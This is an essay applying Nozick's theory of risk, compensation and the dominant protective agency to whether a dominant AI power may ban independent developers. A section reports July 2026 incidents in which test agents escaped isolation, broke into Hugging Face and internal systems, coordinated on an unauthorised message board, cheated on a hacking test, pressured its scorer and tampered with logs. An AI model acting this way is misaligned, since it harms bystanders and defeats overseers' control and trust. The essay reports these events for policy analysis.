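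Nozick's demand for adequate compensation would rule out the more absurd of these examples, but the party with the power to forbid would still be the judge of the danger. Warren adds that Nozick's agency may forbid a method even when it knows too little to judge whether the method is reliable. Outsiders can seldom fully assess a new AI laboratory's methods, so a dominant power could use this rule to close almost any laboratory without finding anything wrong with it.

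Rothbard also denies that anyone can measure most risks. He argues that probabilities have a clear meaning for similar random events that repeat, such as lottery draws or spins of a roulette wheel, but not for most human actions. Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from AI in that way. But a risk that nobody can measure may still be large, and a householder facing a robber's gun may defend himself without knowing the odds that it is loaded.

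Warren uses the robber to make the opposite point. The householder is uncertain about the gun, but he can reasonably judge that an attack has begun. If known robbers meet for pizza, the chance of a robbery may go up, but nobody is attacking anyone. Warren thinks this is a difference in kind, and that Nozick blurs it by treating both cases as questions of probability. Warren would let people defend themselves once an aggressive act has started, without setting a threshold of risk.

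Mack gives the best defence of Nozick here. Suppose your neighbour has a huge dead tree with a 10% chance of falling on your house in a storm. That risk may be too small to justify making him pay the whole cost of removing the tree, but more than you should have to put up with. Mack thinks you may require him to have it taken down if you pay some or all of the bill. He places this risk between those so small that you must tolerate them and those so great that you may end them without paying.

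A neighbour whose tree might fall on people isn't attacking anyone, and neither is a developer whose AI system might escape his control. Rothbard's principle, as he states it, seems to require you to wait until the tree falls or the system escapes. That is a serious drawback, even for a clear rule, and it gets worse the more people are at risk.

But the tree example also shows how narrow the case for a compensated ban is. If the tree were almost certain to fall on a crowded school, the neighbour could hardly expect the school to pay for its removal. If it were sound, nobody could make him cut it down. By the same reasoning, a dominant power would owe compensation for stopping a moderate risk, owe nothing for stopping an extreme one, and have to leave a slight one alone. The critics want to abolish the middle category, so that a dominant power could either stop a project in self-defence, without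 compensation, or have to leave it alone.

Even if Rothbard is right, his argument doesn't protect every independent developer. He regards taxation as theft and therefore considers every state illegitimate. A private company or a group of volunteers could appeal to his principle, but a government laboratory that runs on taxes could not. Many of the rivals a dominant power would want to stop are governments, or companies that depend on them.

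### Paying for what one takes

Critics also object that compensation makes up for a wrong without making it permissible. Rothbard says he may not break into a house and smash the furniture just because he is ready to pay. He quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who wrote that "compensation does not make an aggression permissible or justified".

Nozick never claimed that payment always justifies force. As Warren points out, payment helps justify force only when someone uses it to reduce a risk that the other person is imposing. The man who smashes furniture isn't reducing any such risk. Mack complained to Warren that Barnett begs the question, because calling the ban an aggression assumes that the independent had a right to carry on, which Nozick disputes.

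Mack largely agrees with Nozick but has his own objection. Nozick's book opens by treating rights as boundaries that nobody may cross for the sake of a greater good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces this to his view that people lead separate lives, so a loss to one person isn't cancelled by a gain to another. According to Warren, Mack thinks the chapter on risk tacitly replaces these boundaries with liabilities, a move from a property rule to a liability rule.

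When Nozick turns to property, he again treats rights as boundaries. He says taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, and he doesn't think a government could justify it by supplying services of equal value. The owner of a forbidden laboratory might ask why his laboratory has weaker protection than his salary. Nozick could answer that earning a salary endangers nobody. Mack suggests a more general solution, in which Nozick would start by treating rights as claims to compensation and then argue that they should work as boundaries in most situations.

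A problem with this repair is that if risk and compensation decide when a boundary holds, small changes in how people weigh them can change what rights anyone has. Warren thinks rights treated this way become one more item in a cost-benefit calculation. He finds signs of this in Nozick's later work, since in 1989 Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and accepted far more government.

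How serious this is for a ban on AI depends on how much the dominant power pays. An owner who receives full compensation ends up no worse off, so he can't easily complain that he has been sacrificed for other people's safety. Compensation for disadvantage gives him less and may leave him with a large loss. To justify that loss, the dominant power has to say he had no clear right to impose the danger. The critics will then ask why it owes him anything. Nozick considered the argument that you either have a right to forbid an activity and needn't pay, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it. He called this dilemma "too short". Mack's tree example shows why someone might agree with him. The neighbour's claim to keep the tree is too weak to override your claim to safety, but strong enough that he shouldn't bear the whole loss.

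Rothbard also attacks Nozick's test for an unproductive exchange, which is whether you would be as well off if the other person didn't exist. He says that two people bidding for the same painting would each be better off if the other dropped dead, yet neither may throw the other out of the auction. This is a good objection to using the test to decide what to forbid, since a country isn't entitled to ban a foreign AI company just because its own companies would do better without the competition. But unlike a rival bidder, who threatens nothing that belongs to you, a dangerous laboratory threatens your life. The test can help set the compensation for stopping only after someone has shown that there is a danger.

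Finally, Rothbard argues that no outsider can know how much compensation would be enough. If someone slashes a painting that would have sold for $2,000, the owner may have valued it at far more, but he also has a reason to exaggerate. This argument proves less than Rothbard wants, because he and Barnett both want criminals to compensate their victims, which also requires rough estimates. His stronger objection is that Nozick's agency compensates people with services instead of cash, which they could spend as they liked. In a passage that both Rothbard and Warren quote, the libertarian writer Roy Childs objects that Nozick forbids him to use any alternative to the state and then offers him the state as compensation.

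Much the same would happen to a developer who was building AI to be independent of a foreign company, was forbidden to continue, and was compensated with access to that company's models. Warren notes that Nozick seems to let people decline the agency's services but still treats the refused offer as adequate compensation. A developer could reasonably ask instead for money or for access to several competing providers. Because this objection is to one form of compensation, a dominant power could meet it by offering another and keep the ban.

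### A rival who submits to inspection

*The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (Childs, 1977) reverses Nozick's story. In a passage that Rothbard reprints, Childs imagines a new agency that copies the minimal state's procedures and lets the state watch its trials. The state can't call this agency riskier than itself. If the agency is still too dangerous to permit, then so is the state, and others may forbid the state too, as long as they compensate those who lose by the ban.

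Suppose instead that the state lets the agency operate. The state pays for inspections and for the compensation it owes to people it has forbidden to use riskier agencies. The new agency has neither expense, so it can charge less. Customers leave the state for the new agency, the state saves money by cutting the compensation, and more careful rivals enter the market. Eventually the state is one firm among many, and nobody has violated anyone's rights.

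Mack replies that Nozick gives the dominant agency a right to inspect its rivals. It may demand evidence that a rival's methods are about as safe as its own, keep checking, and forbid methods it judges too dangerous. Mack thinks this effectively turns the rival into a dependent affiliate. The rival has the same right to inspect the dominant agency but lacks the strength to use it, so Nozick says the dominant agency has a monopoly in fact but not by right. Mack compares the agencies to two people who notice an abandoned $20 bill. Both are free to take it, and the slower one has no grounds for complaint.

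Comparing a dominant power that forbids its rivals to the faster of two people picking up a bill is weak at the crucial point, because picking up the bill takes nothing from the slower person and closing his business does. If both parties have a right to inspect, strength can explain why only one of them does it, but it can't make that party's judgement correct, and Nozick grants everyone only the right to apply the principle correctly. Rothbard asks what should stop the independents from forbidding the dominant agency's own risky activities. In practice, they are too weak to do so. If several AI powers were about equally strong, they could all claim the same right against one another, and Nozick's theory would not determine who should give way.

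Childs's argument defeats a ban on everyone outside the dominant power, but not a compensated ban on a laboratory that really is more dangerous. If an independent developer adopted the leader's safety measures, opened his laboratory to its inspectors and achieved the same results, the leader would have to leave him alone unless it stopped its own development too. The market process Childs predicts is less certain for AI, because the leader might control the chips that any challenger would need.

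Childs later gave up anarchism. In *Anarchist Illusions* (Childs 1994), a fragment published after his death, he says he was wrong and calls the doctrine incoherent. His editor recalls him saying that the hostage crisis in Iran had been a turning point, because nobody had the authority to negotiate the hostages' release. But he died before writing the refutation he had promised, so he left his earlier arguments unanswered.

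### Resilience instead of a ban

Sanders also suggests that the agency could protect its clients with armed guards and strong locks, a possibility Nozick hardly discusses. These might reduce the danger enough that the agency would not need to forbid anything. This objection does apply to the compensated ban, because a dominant power that can make its people safe at a reasonable cost without coercing anyone has a much weaker case for coercion, however well it pays.

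The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which prepares society to prevent and absorb harm no matter who has the technology. Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Resilience includes better computer security, stronger public institutions and early warning of accidents.

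Part of their argument is that defences can work better outside the AI system than inside it. An AI system that writes an email often can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the text may be identical. The recipient's mail filter and browser can check where the message came from and where its links lead. A hospital that has fixed its software is also safer from every attacker, including one whose AI the ban failed to reach.

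Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nonproliferation would be brittle. Knowledge of how to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so a ban would need ever more intrusive enforcement. If the ban failed because someone stole the leader's model weights, a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Thousands of services might also depend on the same few permitted models and share their flaws. A dominant power that compensated everyone with access to its own model would increase this dependence, because a single fault could then affect the compensated countries as well as its own.

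The argument depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control and having time to learn from mistakes. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But relying on gradual adaptation could also make matters worse if AI turns out not to be one. Defences that improve after each accident are of little use if society can't recover from the first serious one, and even a fast-moving epidemic could do its damage before hospitals had adapted.

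In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann also warn against central power. They prefer a world in which many parties watch and restrain one another to one with a single guardian. A guardian could go wrong, and rivals who saw one about to emerge would have a reason to attack first. So trying to become the dominant power could cause the catastrophe that the power was supposed to prevent. But mutual restraint works only if the parties can see what the others are doing and no party can do irreparable harm on its own.

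Open-weight models are the extreme case of this disagreement. Security researchers can look for weaknesses in them without the leader's permission, and anyone who has downloaded one can adapt it to a local language and keep using it after a quarrel with the developer. A university or a small country can't get that independence from rented access. But an attacker can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Open models therefore strengthen the case for resilience only when defenders can use them at least as well as attackers.

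### Freedom for whom

A dominant power can also use the argument against dominance to protect itself. Legal scholar Julie Cohen's *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), whose title plays on Nozick's, is about the few very rich men who control the largest technology companies. She traces their power partly to how they have arranged corporate governance and partly to their companies' control of infrastructure that others need. They can describe any limit on what they build as an attack on liberty, while everyone who depends on their systems has little choice about the terms.

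Nozick's theory offers limited help in restraining a dominant power, because his minimal state is a business. Mack describes it as having customers and stockholders instead of citizens and voters, and a chief executive instead of a president. It sells protection for a fee and raises no taxes. It has no constitution or separation of powers, and it can decide whether a potential competitor is reliable enough to operate. Mack asks what would restrain such a company and finds Nozick's answer thin, since Nozick mostly notes that others may try to win its customers away.

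A large AI company could therefore use libertarian arguments first to resist regulation and later to forbid its rivals. It could tell governments that risk alone violates nobody's rights and then, once dominant, say that it is only protecting its customers from reckless outsiders. Cohen's worry isn't enough to justify a ban, since a ban might give more power to the same few companies. But removing the ban would not by itself give people a choice if only those companies could afford to train the leading models.

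### People who never agreed to the risk

Opponents of a ban still have to say what should happen when an independent developer creates a real risk of killing people who never consented to it. Rothbard answers that in a free society each person properly assumes the risks to his own body and property. He can buy insurance or take precautions, but he may not force others to make the world safer for him. This argument is much less convincing when the danger falls on strangers who never agreed to it than when an investor risks his own money.

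Warren acknowledges part of the difficulty in a footnote, conceding that his account of aggressive acts would not obviously cover bans on drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". An AI training run that might escape control is such an experiment. The developer means no harm and threatens nobody, so on Warren's account self-defence might not be justified until it was too late to help.

Many believers in natural rights make an exception for catastrophe. Warren imagines a Professor Evil who has built a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and he thinks killing a mad scientist to save the world is acceptable. Nozick left open whether rights give way in such cases. But the exception Warren describes applies when catastrophe is imminent, and people disagree about AI largely because they can't tell how near a catastrophe is. A laboratory might look like any other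 until its system escaped human control.

If the opponents extend the exception to serious but uncertain dangers, they bring back the judgements of probability that Rothbard wanted to exclude. Their rule would also be harsher than Nozick's, because the exception as Warren states it doesn't require anyone to compensate the person who is stopped. If they keep the exception narrow, they must either rely on defences that would survive a first failure or accept that some people will die for the sake of a developer's freedom. Inspection is a partial solution because it can reveal a danger without closing a laboratory, but a developer may refuse to let inspectors in. A defender of open development would then have to say whether the refusal alone justifies force, and Rothbard's principle implies that it doesn't.

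## Whose AI development is riskier, and who may judge

Nozick thinks that people may sometimes use force against someone who won't show that his methods are safe. He has trials in mind. Suppose an independent decides that one of the agency's clients has robbed him, tries the client by some method of his own and comes to punish him. According to Nozick, the accused may demand enough information to see that the method is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use. If he doesn't get it, he may resist, or his agency may do so on his behalf. This right is procedural because it concerns how people reach a decision about you, whether or not the decision is correct.

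### What the agency may stop

Any trial method that ever punishes anyone will sometimes punish the innocent, and extra safeguards let more of the guilty go free. Nozick imagines a person who wants to minimise

(chance of wrongful punishment × harm of the punishment) + (chance of suffering a crime × harm of the crime).

A person choosing a method of determining guilt would add safeguards until the next one exposed him to more harm from crime than it saved him from wrongful punishment. People weigh these harms differently, so they would choose different methods. Nozick concludes that nobody may ban a method merely because it is slightly riskier than the one he prefers, since his own will be slightly riskier than somebody else's. People must tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of their own and may forbid only those that are far more dangerous. Nozick doesn't say how far the neighborhood extends.

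The agency also has no right to insist on approving every method in advance. If each person could punish anyone who used a method he hadn't approved, a criminal could escape justice by approving nothing. The agency's clients therefore don't have this right, so the agency doesn't either. But it may publish a list of the methods it accepts, and Nozick remarks that using any other method would then take courage.

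This distinction separates two AI policies that can look alike. A dominant power that forbids all large training runs until it approves them is claiming a right that Nozick denies. If it instead requires evidence of safety and stops only developers who supply none or whose evidence is bad, it stays much closer to what he allows. A fixed training limit that applies only to outsiders also fails his test, because it stops developers however good their evidence is.

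Checking the evidence takes time, and Nozick thinks the agency must pay for the delay. It owes full compensation if the method it held up turns out to be reliable, but only compensation for disadvantage if the method turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a dominant power halts a laboratory for six months, which costs the owner $300 million. If the inspectors clear the laboratory, the dominant power owes the full $300 million. If they find it unsafe, and the owner has other profitable work, it may owe nothing. A dominant power that does its own inspecting could therefore save $300 million by finding the laboratory unsafe. Nozick asks in passing who should bear the burden of proof, but he doesn't answer.

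Nozick is more definite about how carefully people must check the facts before they act. He holds that if you know an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, you may not do it until you have put yourself in the best feasible position to find out whether the condition holds. Someone who punishes a thief after reading tea leaves therefore acts wrongly even if the man is a thief. By the same reasoning, a developer who releases a powerful system without proper tests acts wrongly even if nothing goes wrong. The rule also limits the dominant power, because permanently closing a harmless laboratory would violate its owner's rights. If the dominant power closed a laboratory on the basis of rumours and satellite pictures when the owner had offered to let inspectors in, it would act wrongly even if the laboratory was dangerous.

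### Judging one's own case

Only the agency is strong enough to enforce its view of other people's methods, and Nozick expects it to have a strong tendency to find those methods unreliable or unfair, even when they are the same as its own. Childs's imaginary rival, which copied the state's procedures, would therefore have good reason to worry.

Nozick also considers two groups that each trust their own methods and think the other's are very dangerous. Telling them that whoever is right should prevail will only start a fight, since each believes it is right. They might look for a neutral procedure, but they may disagree about which procedures are neutral and how to settle that disagreement. Sometimes one side will reasonably prefer conflict to losing. He regards this as a part of the human condition that a state doesn't remove.

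In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's theory of risk, the philosopher Joshua Rabinowitz (1978) objects that this leaves far too much to power. He asks whether an independent in a dispute with one of the agency's clients would have a lawyer or a right of appeal, whether he could compel the agency's clients to give evidence, and how much the agency would spend on investigating his complaints. Rabinowitz finds no answers in Nozick's book, and he argues that an agency long in power could treat unpopular people very badly without breaking Nozick's rules.

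Before losing his laboratory, an independent developer would want to see the evidence against it and put his case to someone other than his competitor. He would also want to see the dominant power's safety records. Nozick's test is comparative, so he can't show that his methods are about as safe as the dominant power's if that power keeps its failures secret.

### The incidents of July 2026

Some of those failures have become public. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an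 internal research model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the models' behaviour by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents (copies of AI models that act through software tools) had used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI was running them in separate environments. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's full report of August 2026, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

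In July, Fortune (2026) reported, drawing on Hugging Face's account, that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either explanation, the agents did not intend to cause damage, but that is little comfort to a bystander, because a system that breaks into a stranger's computers to improve its test score might do so again for some equally harmless purpose.

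OpenAI's supervision matters more for Nozick's test than the agents' motives. Drawing on OpenAI's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour had emerged in May, more than two months before the breach, and that the company called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. A developer who learns this way that he has attacked someone can't expect others to accept his methods on his word.

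OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That is reassuring about those products, but the danger came from a model inside the laboratory, before any release.

Other leading developers have had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them would take a long chain of guesses. But they make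 it hard for any leading developer to claim that its own methods are reliable and a careful outsider's are not.

### Whether independents are safer

Incident counts do not show that independents are safer. Much of what people know about the July attack comes from OpenAI's logs and from investigators it let in. A small laboratory with poor monitoring might have had the same accident and never noticed. Counting incidents would then make the developers who look least carefully appear safest. Leading companies also run more capable models and test them more often, so they have more chances to fail.

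A fair comparison would run the same tests on similar models, with the same access to internal systems, and measure how often each developer lost control. Grading companies on their published safety policies can't replace this, because a company may not follow its policy. Testing finished products can't replace it either, because that would have missed an attack by a research model. Even good data on small failures would be weak evidence of the chance of a very large one, which might happen in a different way.

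Releasing open-weight models is the clearest case of a method that differs in kind. The reduced safeguards in OpenAI's tests were temporary and confined to one company, which could shut its agents down when it discovered what they had done. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so all his checking has to succeed before he decides to publish.

However, open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones at any given time. Some closed model could probably already do whatever a new open model can, so defenders have had time to find and repair the weaknesses it exploits, though this protects people only if defenders use that time. The lag also gives the leading developer no reason to feel superior, because that developer reaches each dangerous capability first, when nobody has experience controlling it.

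So a dominant power could reasonably judge that publishing a model as capable as the one behind the July attack falls outside the neighbourhood of its own methods. It would find it much harder to say the same of the methods of an independent developer who kept his weights secure, watched his agents closely and let inspectors see the results.

### Twenty small risks

An independent might pass this test and still add to a danger that people have good reason to stop. Suppose each of twenty independents has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while the dominant developer has a 1% chance. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the twenty causes a catastrophe is

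1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 1.98%.

Every independent is ten times safer than the developer that wants to ban him, yet together they are almost twice as dangerous.

Nozick recognized that many acts may each carry too little risk to frighten anyone, while all of them together are frightening. Banning every one would be needlessly strict, because some could continue without harm. A central authority could tax them or decide which were valuable enough to keep, but the state of nature has no such authority. Nozick later allows that people could jointly prohibit the dangerous total. But he denies that they, or any agency, could choose which independents may continue, since no individual had that right to transfer.

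If people were willing to accept a risk of about 1% from the independents as a group, ten of the twenty could continue. Nozick suggests that the independents might distribute a limited number of permits at random, and perhaps be allowed to sell them. But each independent would do best by staying out of the agreement while the others cut back. He could keep his laboratory, add only 0.1% to the total risk, and ask why he should be the one to stop.

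Rabinowitz shows how strange the results can be. Suppose one man owns several factories whose combined pollution is dangerous enough for his neighbours to forbid, and he sells each factory to a different buyer. The pollution is the same, but the neighbours can no longer forbid it because no single owner does enough harm. An AI company could do the same by turning its riskiest projects into separate firms. The dominant developer's 1% might also consist of ten projects with a risk of about 0.1% each, in which case each project is exactly as dangerous as an independent's and differs only in who owns it.

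In another of Nozick's examples, factories on one side of a lake send smoke to the other side. Most people would expect the agency on the polluting side to control the total pollution, as if the agency were a single polluter. Nozick can't require this, because each factory owner acts separately. Governments could do this for AI by each accepting a limit on the total risk from their territory and dividing that limit among their developers.

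Nozick did consider a principle that would let a group enforce such a limit. This principle of fairness says that people who benefit from others' cooperation must do their share. He imagines neighbours who take turns broadcasting entertainment over a public address system, and denies that you owe them a day's work because you sometimes enjoyed listening. Rabinowitz agrees about the broadcasts but thinks protection from harm is different. He would let people enforce rules that keep the total risk down, even against people who never consented, and he admits that this breaks with Nozick's view of rights. He has good reason to, because a person can do without music more easily than he can live with a danger that others have agreed to reduce and he keeps increasing.

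A limit on total risk can't apply only to independent developers. Closing the dominant developer would remove as much risk as closing ten independents, and would disturb one business instead of ten. Anyone who defends a ban on independents by adding up their small risks has to explain why they don't also count the dominant developer's larger one.

The 2% sum may also be too high. If all twenty independents built on the same published model and shared its one dangerous flaw, they might all fail in the same circumstances, and the chance of catastrophe from the whole group could be as low as 0.1%. The true figure would be between 0.1% and 2%, depending on how strongly their failures were connected. A dominant power would have to know what the independents had in common before adding their risks together.

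### The risk that a monopoly adds

A ban also creates a new danger because it leaves one party in control of a technology that everyone else may depend on. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which leading AI companies join with governments for security reasons, absorb other industries, and punish a country or firm by cutting off its access. Once rulers no longer needed most people as workers or soldiers, they would have less reason to maintain schools or democratic institutions. In the worst case, he thinks most of the population could end up destitute or dead. He presents this as an unlikely extreme and gives no probability for it, but he argues that oligarchy or tyranny might not be much better than losing control of AI.

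If such an outcome counts as a catastrophe too, it belongs in the sum. Let D be the dominant developer's yearly risk, p the risk from each of n independents, and m the extra risk from monopoly. Without the ban, the total is 1 − (1 − D)(1 − p)ⁿ. With it, the total is 1 − (1 − D)(1 − m). The ban therefore reduces the total only if

m < 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 1.98% in the example. The table uses the same invented figures and again supposes that the risks are unrelated.

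| Who builds advanced AI | Added risk from monopoly | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant developer and twenty independents | None | 2.96% |
| Dominant developer and ten independents | None | 1.99% |
| Twenty independents only | None | 1.98% |
| Dominant developer only | None | 1.00% |
| Dominant developer only | 1% | 1.99% |
| Dominant developer only | 2% | 2.98% |
| Dominant developer only | 3% | 3.97% |

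As long as the ban doesn't change the dominant developer's own risk, that risk cancels out of the inequality, so it could be 0.01% or 10% without affecting whether the ban makes people safer. Nozick's comparison is between the independents and the leader, but whether the ban lowers total risk depends on whether the independents are more dangerous than a monopoly.

The ban would probably change D in practice. A leader with no rivals might slow down and be more careful. If D fell from 1% to 0.6%, the ban would be worth having until the monopoly added about 2.4%. But a leader without competitors or critics might grow careless, and if D rose to 1.5%, the ban would stop helping once the monopoly added about 1.5%. If five independents evaded the ban by going into hiding and became twice as dangerous, that limit would fall to about 1%.

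The monopoly's risk is also likely to change as other countries lose their engineers and come to rely on the leader's models. Suppose it starts at 0.5% a year and rises by half a percentage point each year. If D stays the same and nobody evades the ban, the ban would reduce the danger for three years and slightly increase it in the fourth. A dominant power that wanted its ban to be about safety would therefore need someone else to review it regularly, since the dominant power itself would now be the danger in question.

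### Choosing a judge

The dominant power has the experts, the computers and the means to act quickly, and it has probably seen more dangerous behaviour in its own models than anyone else has. These are good reasons to let it give evidence about whose AI development is riskier, but they don't make a strong case for letting it decide. It gains a market and saves compensation by finding its rivals unsafe, and it can't be relied on to count the risk of its own monopoly.

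An outside auditor has less to gain, and the investigation of the July attack gives some idea of how an outside audit can work. METR and Redwood found out in detail what the agents had done and published it, but OpenAI set the terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although by the company's own account the behaviour had begun in May. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report, notes that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI also had the power to redact, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they marked in the text.

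In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that the NTSB has. The NTSB investigates air crashes in the United States and doesn't need an airline's invitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' findings.

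If an auditor can force its way into an independent's laboratory but needs permission to enter the dominant power's, its comparison of the two will be worthless. It would need the same powers over both, and funding that neither developer controlled. Even then, it could only report how dangerous each laboratory seems to be. It would have no special right to decide how much danger people should have to accept.

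A treaty body could claim a better right to judge, because it could represent the people at risk. The legal philosopher Charles Fried thought people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, since each would gain the same freedom. Nozick replied that a child who dies from such a risk never got anything comparable in return. Countries with no AI laboratories are in the child's position, because they bear the risk from laboratories elsewhere. A treaty body made up only of countries developing AI would therefore be approving an exchange whose burdens fell largely on others. Rabinowitz argues that everyone affected should have some say in the rules, partly because people tend to interpret a common principle to suit themselves and need someone to contradict them.

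On Nozick's own theory, however, a treaty body has no more authority over an outsider than its members had separately. A hundred governments can bind one another by treaty, but if none of them could rightfully close a foreign laboratory alone, they can't do so together. Their agreement may make a mistaken judgement less likely, and it gives an independent somewhere to appeal, but they must still show that his laboratory is dangerous. Rabinowitz's enforceable limit would give the body more authority, but it requires abandoning Nozick's view that groups acquire no new rights. Anyone who wants to ban twenty small risks because of their total must abandon that view too.

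Treaty bodies are also slow, and their members vote for reasons unrelated to safety. If an independent's system were about to escape, the dominant power would probably have to act alone. It could submit the decision to the treaty body afterwards, with an auditor to establish the facts, and agree in advance to pay full compensation and let the laboratory reopen if the body ruled against it. An independent who thought the judges biased could still refuse to recognise them, and Nozick offers no procedure that the independent would be bound to accept.

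## How much compensation would be enough

A judge who rightly closed an independent's laboratory would still have to decide how much to compensate its owner. Nozick describes three possible amounts, which can differ greatly.

If you do something to a person, Nozick counts a payment as full compensation when it leaves him no worse off than if you had left him alone and paid him nothing. Market compensation is the price the two of you would have agreed on beforehand. It is usually higher, because someone who is free to refuse can ask for part of your gain as well as enough to cover his loss. Compensation for disadvantage, usually the lowest of the three, only brings him up to other people's normal situation.

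### One laboratory, three prices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent developer's AI would be worth 100 to him and cost 40 to build, leaving him 60. The dominant power forbids the project and gives him free access to its own model, which is worth 45 to him. People who never develop AI buy the same access for 5, which leaves them 40. He is better off than they are, so the dominant power owes him nothing more for disadvantage and could even charge him the 5. Full compensation would take another 15, to bring him back to 60. If the dominant power gains enough from the ban to pay up to 30 on top of the access, a free negotiation would end between 15 and 30. Nozick thinks that nobody has an acceptable theory of the fair price within such a range, so he would ordinarily leave it to the two parties.

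Let V be the value of the developer's own AI, C its cost, A the value of access and N what people who never develop AI have. Beyond the access, the dominant power owes

N − A for disadvantage, or (V − C) − A for full compensation,

and nothing where the result is negative.

The cost C is deducted from the compensation because the developer no longer has to pay it. His own model would be worth 55 more to him than the access he gets, but he can't ask for the full 55 because stopping has saved him 40. Nozick makes the same deduction for the epileptic driver. Those who keep him off the road needn't pay his whole taxi bill, since he no longer buys petrol, insurance or repairs.

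This deduction is fair only if the independent can spend what he saves. Nozick's independents punished wrongdoers with their own time and energy, so a ban leaves them with free time but no extra cash to buy protection. If they are poor, the agency has to make up the difference. Volunteers building an open-weight model on donated computers would be in the same position, because a ban would free their time but give them no money to pay for a subscription.

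Nozick also expects people to respond sensibly to a loss. If the developer's engineers and machines could earn 10 doing something else, he can't leave them idle and charge the dominant power for the loss. Rabinowitz points out that Nozick never explains what counts as a reasonable precaution, or whether anyone may enforce a convention about it against a person who hasn't accepted it. A dominant power would be tempted to assume that frontier engineers can easily find other work.

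Money already spent has the opposite effect. Suppose the ban comes after the developer has spent 30 of the 40 on things he can't resell. Stopping now saves him only 10. He ends up with 45 − 30 = 15, while he would have had 60 without the ban and other people have 40.

| Situation when the ban begins | Owed for disadvantage | Owed as full compensation | Negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent yet | 0 | 15 | 15 to 30 |
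| Nothing spent yet, and staff and machines can earn 10 elsewhere | 0 | 5 | 5 to 30 |
| 30 already spent | 25 | 45 | No deal |

The choice of standard can therefore determine whether the ban happens. In the last row, the dominant power would pay 25 for a ban that is worth 30 to it, but it wouldn't pay 45. Nozick expected the duty to compensate to deter foolish bans, but under his lower standard the dominant power could impose a ban that costs the developer 45 and is worth only 30 to itself.

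### Paying someone to stop

Nozick wouldn't let the developer hold out for 30, because paying someone not to endanger you is an unproductive exchange, in which the person paid may charge only for what he gives up.

Suppose your neighbour wants to put up an ugly building on his own land, as he has every right to do, and you pay him to drop the plan. Nozick counts this as a productive exchange, even though you would be better off if the neighbour didn't exist, and the neighbour can charge whatever you agree to pay. Now suppose he never wanted the building and drew up the plan only to be paid for abandoning it. If everyone knew such payments were impossible, he would have no plan, and you would be no worse off. This exchange is unproductive, and the neighbour may charge nothing because he gives up nothing. Similarly, a writer who comes across someone's secret may charge that person for leaving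 it out of a book, but only as much as the writer expects to lose in royalties.

A government that announced an AI programme only to collect money for cancelling it would therefore get nothing. The formula for full compensation gives the same answer if the government reports its figures honestly. If an AI would be worth 30 and cost 40 to build, its owner is better off without it. But outsiders can't easily tell what a government expected to gain. The best evidence is probably what it spent before anyone offered to pay. Free access might also tempt ordinary buyers to start sham projects to save the 5 they now pay, which is a good reason to charge independents the same price as everyone else.

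Only some motives deserve compensation. Nozick allows that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently for keeping them, but a racketeer can't charge for giving up the pleasure of hurting people, because he had no right to hurt them. A country could likewise seek compensation for lost national pride, but not for losing the power to frighten its neighbours.

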